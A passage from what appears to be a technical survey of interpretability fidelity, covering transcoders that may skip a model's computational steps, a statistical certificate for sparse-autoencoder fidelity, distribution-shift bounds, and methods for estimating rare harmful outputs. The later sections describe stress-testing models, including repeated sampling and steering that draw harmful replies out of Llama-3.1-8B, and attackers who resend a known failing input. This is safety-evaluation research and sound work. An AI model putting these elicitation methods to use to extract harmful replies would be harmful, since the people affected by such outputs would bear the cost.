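This is a simplified illustration, not the transcoder's actual weights. It agrees with the original on all 16 inputs and on every fraction between −1 and 1, because both i and i′ equal |a − b| + |c − d| − 3 there when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Their slopes also match in that range, so comparing the Jacobians of the final outputs wouldn't reveal the difference.

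Outside that range, the original and the table can disagree. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives e = 1.5 and i = 0.5, while the table gives 0. A tester who tries larger numbers can therefore find the difference. Similarly, (1, 1, 0) exposes the feature for p. Testing a wider range of inputs can help when two mechanisms give different outputs on some possible input, as it would have with the wrongly signed length.

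But if the network only receives values between −1 and 1, no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the table from the original. The same is true of two correct sorting programs. This limit remains even after the tester has tried every possible input, so it isn't caused by sampling.

That second situation is harmless for somebody who only wants to predict outputs. It matters to a researcher who wants to know how the model reached its answer, for instance whether it calculated the result or recalled it. It also matters for predicting the effect of a change to the model. Someone relying on the table would expect switching off e, f, g and h to leave i unchanged, but in the original i would then always be 0. Trying this on the original would settle the question, provided the researcher knows which units to switch off.

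Olah argues against being too pessimistic, because a transcoder replaces the model one step at a time and has to match the model's true activations after each step. Two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same program, while programs that only had to match in their final output could differ much more. In the Boolean network, matching one layer at a time did prevent the shortcut, and the per-layer transcoder recovered both steps.

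This argument doesn't rule out a different mechanism between one layer's input and its output, since the feature for p arose within a single layer. It is also weaker for cross-layer transcoders. In the Boolean network, the cross-layer transcoder matched every layer's output but still skipped a step, because it could compute the second layer's output directly from the first layer's input.

### How far the toys apply to language models

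The toy networks show that training can favour the wrong mechanism, but not how often this happens in a large model. A lookup table is small when there are only 16 inputs. To combine ten XORs in the same way, the hand-built network would need 21 units, while a table would need 1,024 entries for the true cases alone. Similarly, p made up 5% of the inputs in Olah's experiment, whereas hardly any exact activation is that common in a large model, although software licences and other boilerplate do recur word for word.

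The researchers who built the Boolean network used one such text, the MIT software licence, to trace how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With per-layer transcoders, the graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The same features were active on a licence the researchers had made up, and steering them changed the predicted verb forms in both texts. With a cross-layer transcoder, the graph ran almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, as if the model had memorised it. The two graphs imply different mechanisms for the same prediction. The steering results favour the per-layer graph, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the cross-layer graph could still be correct for the memorised text.

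Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, come closer to a test on real language. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Each MLP's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron, which a transcoder ought to recover. They gave the transcoder as many features as the MLP has neurons, and the same limit of eight active at a time. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

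Rarely active neurons may explain part of that gap, because they count as much as any other neuron in the average similarity but have almost no effect on the reconstruction error. If they do, the transcoder's worst mistakes would be on unusual inputs. Korznikov and colleagues could test this by sorting the similarities by how often each neuron is active.

In larger models, researchers can compare Jacobians even when they don't know the mechanism. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it replaces in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from transcoder features that closely resemble single neurons. The other features alone had a similarity of about 0.05. Superposition should lower these figures somewhat, so we can't tell from them how much of the mismatch comes from a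 wrong mechanism. But they suggest that many features improve the reconstruction without following the MLP's computation.

The same paper reports preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. That fits the idea that features can skip steps, but a feature the model itself spreads over several layers could produce the same pattern.

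The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such problems don't invalidate cross-layer transcoders, but that researchers should check fidelity on the particular model and task before drawing strong conclusions. To draw conclusions about the mechanism, they also need to test what happens when the model's activations are changed, as Anthropic did in its perturbation tests, because a replacement model could score perfectly on every prompt for the task and still use a different mechanism.

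## A statistical certificate for sparse autoencoder fidelity

A fidelity score from a sample only estimates the average over all text of the same kind, and the true average may be worse. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive a bound, which they call a certificate, that allows for this sampling error. They computed it for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with existing SAEs, using 32-token passages from the English part of C4, a large collection of web pages. The certificate concerns only the model's predictions, so a substitute that reaches them by a different mechanism can still pass.

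### The four parts of the bound

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and run the later layers as usual. They average the next-token loss over each passage and measure it in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). A probability near zero would make the loss almost unlimited, and no finite sample could then bound its average. They therefore mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

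p̃ = 0.5p + 0.5/V

For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this keeps the loss between 1 and 17.97 bits. The width of that range, Δ, is 16.97 bits, which is also the loss from uniform guessing.

Before the test, they run the SAE on separate calibration text and record every feature that is among the 64 strongest at any token. The certified substitute can use only this pool of features. With a confidence of 1 − δ, the average loss of the original model, R(M), then satisfies

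R(M) ≤ R̂(h) + ε̂ + Δη̂ + s

- R̂(h) is the substitute's average loss on the test passages.
- ε̂ is the average size of the difference in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE in place.
- η̂ is the share of test passages that need a feature outside the pool. The bound charges each of them the full range Δ, as if the missing feature had done the worst possible damage.
- s allows for sampling error in the other three quantities.

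The reasoning is simple. On any passage, the original's loss can't exceed the substitute's loss plus the difference between the two, so the same is true of the averages. The sampling term for N test passages is

s = 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal set δ to 0.05, which gives 95% confidence. For the SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 passages, the parts are:

| Part | Bits |
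|---|---|
| Substitute's loss | 6.206 |
| Loss gap | 0.915 |
| Unseen features (0.0029 × 16.97) | 0.049 |
| Sampling error | 0.748 |
| Total | about 7.92 |

They count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of uniform guessing. At 7.92 bits against 16.97, this one passes easily.

### How weak the standard is

The original model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and bounding it directly, without an SAE, gives 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this bound is tighter than the one they get through the SAE. They use the SAE to find out whether its reconstruction preserves enough of the model's behaviour to support any useful bound.

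The bound is loose partly because it counts the SAE's error twice. The substitute's loss of 6.206 bits is already 0.92 above the original's, and the bound then adds the gap of 0.915. Even with unlimited test data, the bound would fall only to 7.17 bits.

A bound on the gap alone would be more informative about fidelity. The same statistics give an upper bound of 0.915 + 0.208, or about 1.12 bits, on the average gap with 95% confidence. That is a large error, corresponding to a factor of about 2.2 in the probability of the correct token.

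The layer-30 substitute's results on other measures are also modest. Its top token matches the original's 67% of the time, and the KL divergence is 1.11 bits (0.77 nats). These figures are for the SAE without the restriction to the pool, but that restriction changes the loss by only about 0.002 bits. The results for other layers show how much worse a substitute can be and still pass. The fourth column gives the value the bound approaches as the number of test passages grows.

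| Layer | Substitute's loss | Loss gap | Bound with unlimited data | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

At layer 20, the substitute's predictions differ from the original's on almost two thirds of tokens, but with 10,000 passages its bound would be about 13.3 bits, well below 16.97. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a short text, this substitute scores 44.1% and the original 63.4%. The layer 16 substitute only just fails the certificate. Passing therefore rules out little more than a nearly useless substitute.

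The gap can understate the error because it compares average losses over whole passages, where a token that the substitute predicts better can cancel one that it predicts worse. On single tokens at layer 30, the log-probability of the correct token differs by 1.40 bits on average, compared with a gap of 0.915 over passages. But the gap may also overstate the error that comes from the SAE itself. The Llama SAE was built to use 192 features per token, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest so that all three models had the same limit.

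They also compute a stricter certificate that holds for every possible pool of the same size at once. It gives 13.74 bits at layer 30, but it isn't needed when the tester fixes the pool before the test, as they did.

### The unseen-feature rate as a measure of coverage

The third part of the bound, the unseen-feature rate, measures how often new text activates a feature that the calibration text never activated. It is also useful on its own as a rough equivalent of statement coverage for an SAE. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the rate fell quickly as the amount of calibration text increased.

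| Calibration tokens | Share of dictionary in the pool | Passages with an unseen feature | Certificate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 million | 97.8% | 24.7% | 12.05 |
| 0.56 million | 99.0% | 6.7% | 9.00 |
| 1.12 million | 99.5% | 1.8% | 8.17 |
| 2.24 million | 99.7% | 0.3% | 7.92 |

The substitute's loss and the gap hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from better coverage. The top row also shows that covering most of the dictionary isn't enough. A passage has 2,048 places for a feature, 64 at each of 32 tokens, and a single unseen feature counts against the passage. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B had rates below 0.6% even with the least calibration text.

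Like statement coverage, the rate misses some gaps. A feature counts as covered after one appearance, and the rate ignores combinations, so an input that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way counts as fully covered. The rate also can't detect a concept for which the dictionary has no feature. The Qwen SAE trained on the Pile, for example, had no single feature close to the refusal direction. On a harmful request, it would still use roughly its 64 strongest features, and all of them might be in the pool.

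### Removing rare features and corrupting the text

To test the role of rare features, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed from the pool every feature that appeared fewer than 50 times in the 2.24 million calibration tokens, about 17,400 of the dictionary's 131,072 features. The unseen-feature rate rose to 88.5% and the certificate rose to 22.9 bits, which is worse than uniform guessing. But the substitute's measured loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits.

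The worst-case penalty therefore greatly overestimated the average harm. Most test passages contained at least one removed feature, so losing one usually did little harm. But rare features may still matter, because the average could hide severe errors on a few tokens.

In another test, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal still drew the pool from clean text and evaluated 70,000 passages each of clean English, English with 15% of the tokens replaced at random, and random token sequences. The certificates passed on both kinds of English text and failed on the random tokens.

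The pass with 15% replacement is somewhat encouraging because it shows that a pool from clean text can work for mildly damaged text. But the certificate relied on losses and unseen-feature rates measured on the damaged passages, so a tester who had only the clean results could not have issued it.

The failure on random tokens is less informative than it looks, because even a perfect copy of the original would fail if the tokens were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. No model can have an average loss on such tokens below that of uniform guessing, so any correct upper bound must be at least that high. Because the certificate compares a model's loss with a fixed standard, it can't distinguish a good substitute from a bad one on unpredictable text, though the gap ε̂ still could.

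*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, suggests monitoring a different warning sign while a model is in use, the number of active features, which rose sharply on random noise. This number is easy to measure and needs no labelled examples. But random noise is very unlike ordinary text, and a prompt that gives the year as 2024 would probably cause no such rise. The number also can't rise if the SAE always keeps the same number of features active.

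### Carrying a bound over to other inputs

Every quantity in the certificate is an average over 32-token passages of English web text, so the bound allows errors of any size on a small enough share of passages. Hadad and colleagues, by contrast, proved that their small circuits match the full network on every input in a region. The bound also doesn't automatically apply to conversations, program code or other languages.

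A bound can carry over if the new inputs aren't too different. Let p(x) be the probability that the test distribution yields input x, and q(x) the probability of the same input in deployment. Suppose that q(x) ≤ c·p(x) for every input, so that deployment makes nothing more than c times as likely as the test does. If F is the set of inputs on which the substitute fails, then

failure rate in deployment = Σ q(x) ≤ c Σ p(x) = c × failure rate in the test distribution

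where both sums run over the inputs in F. The failure rate can grow at most c-fold.

For example, if a million tests find no failures, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at about 3 in a million. If c is 100, the rate in deployment is at most about 3 in 10,000. A service with 100 million requests a day could then have up to 30,000 failures a day, rather than 300.

A value of 100 is plausible when only the frequency of each kind of request changes. In the earlier example, 300 of the million test prompts asked for malware, which bounded the failure rate on such prompts at 1%. If they make up 3% of deployment traffic, they are 100 times as common as in the test, and failures on them account for at most 1% of 3% of traffic, which is again 3 in 10,000.

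But the condition has to hold for each individual input, which is much harder to satisfy than a condition on categories. Malware requests in deployment may use wordings that the test distribution almost never produces, which would make c enormous. If the test distribution never produces an input that occurs in deployment, no finite c works. A tester can set such inputs aside and add their share of deployment traffic to the bound, since the substitute might fail on all of them. If they make up 1% of traffic and c is 100 for the rest, the bound becomes 0.03% + 1%, or 1.03%.

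The bound gives no guarantee against an attacker who has found one failing input x. The attacker can send x every time, so its probability in deployment is 1 and c is at least 1/p(x). The failure rate in the test distribution is at least p(x), because x is one of the failures. The bound is c times this failure rate, so it is always at least 100%.

The same argument applies to the average loss gap, because the gap is never negative. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the measured gap is 0.915 bits, so a c of 100 gives a bound of 91.5 bits, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 16.97. If we start from the upper bound of 1.12 bits instead, the guarantee becomes uninformative when c reaches about 15. For the guarantee to be informative at c = 100, the gap would have to be below 0.17 bits before it is multiplied by c.

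The bound on the unseen-feature rate is a little better. The certificate's own sampling term allows a true rate of up to 1.7%, which with c = 100 gives a deployment bound above 100%. An exact calculation for 29 unseen cases in 10,000 lowers the upper limit on the true rate to about 0.4%, so up to 40% of deployment passages could need an unseen feature.

Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for real text. A tester could train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts and use its output to estimate the ratio between p(x) and q(x), but the estimate would be worst for rare prompts, where the classifier has few examples. Testing on a sample of deployment traffic is usually simpler.

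### Estimating the probability of rare failures

The other way to get a stronger guarantee is to estimate very small failure rates without running billions of tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for doing this on small transformers of one, two and four layers. Given a distribution of inputs, each method estimated the probability that the model would rank a particular token highest. Wu and Hilton chose tokens whose true probabilities, measured over more than four billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs.

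Their most successful approach was importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a second distribution, r(x), that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

probability under p = average over draws from r of [p(x)/r(x) if the output occurs, otherwise 0]

Suppose the output has a probability of one in a million, and r makes each input that causes it 100,000 times as likely. About one draw in ten then produces the output, and each of those draws counts as 1/100,000, so the average is one in a million. The estimate is right on average as long as r can yield every input that causes the output. But if the search for a good r never finds such an input, the estimate is zero.

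Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no examples of the rare output. It splits each recorded activation into two parts, recombines parts from different inputs, and counts how many combinations would produce the output. n recorded activations give n² combinations, but the method assumes the two parts are independent. Importance sampling did better overall, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

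Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the rarest outputs, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high. Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of activations pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those pass the next, then after six stages the probability is one in a million. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from one token to another. For a safety test, an estimate that is too high may be better than an estimate of zero, which could be badly misleading.

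Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) later worked with larger models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful output and extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so the forecasts apply to more prompts but not to new kinds of prompts.

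Other methods keep the prompt fixed and look for rare replies to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Taking the most likely token at each step gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them, but 74% got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random attempts. To estimate such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, the researchers sampled from a version of the model that they had steered towards harmful replies, then corrected for the change. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

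In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate rare events without a steered model. They pause a batch of half-written replies at intervals, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is right on average even if they choose badly.

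All these researchers tested whole language models, and nobody appears to have published work applying their methods to a replacement model. Angell and colleagues mention SAEs, but only as another possible way to make a model unsafe. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as "still in its infancy".

Such an application is mathematically possible. The tester would run the original and the replacement on the same input and count a failure if the KL divergence between their outputs exceeded, say, 5 nats. A method that works in stages could first look for inputs above 1 nat, then vary those to find some above 2, and continue up to 5. The tester would also need an input distribution with known probabilities. Wu and Hilton used sequences of independently chosen tokens, which look little like real prompts. A separate language model could supply more natural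 text along with its probability.

For harmful replies, a tester could instead apply one of the fixed-prompt methods to both models and compare how often each produces such a reply. If the original complies with a request once in 10,000 attempts and the replacement once in 100, the replacement is a poor guide to that behaviour, even if both refuse in almost every ordinary test.
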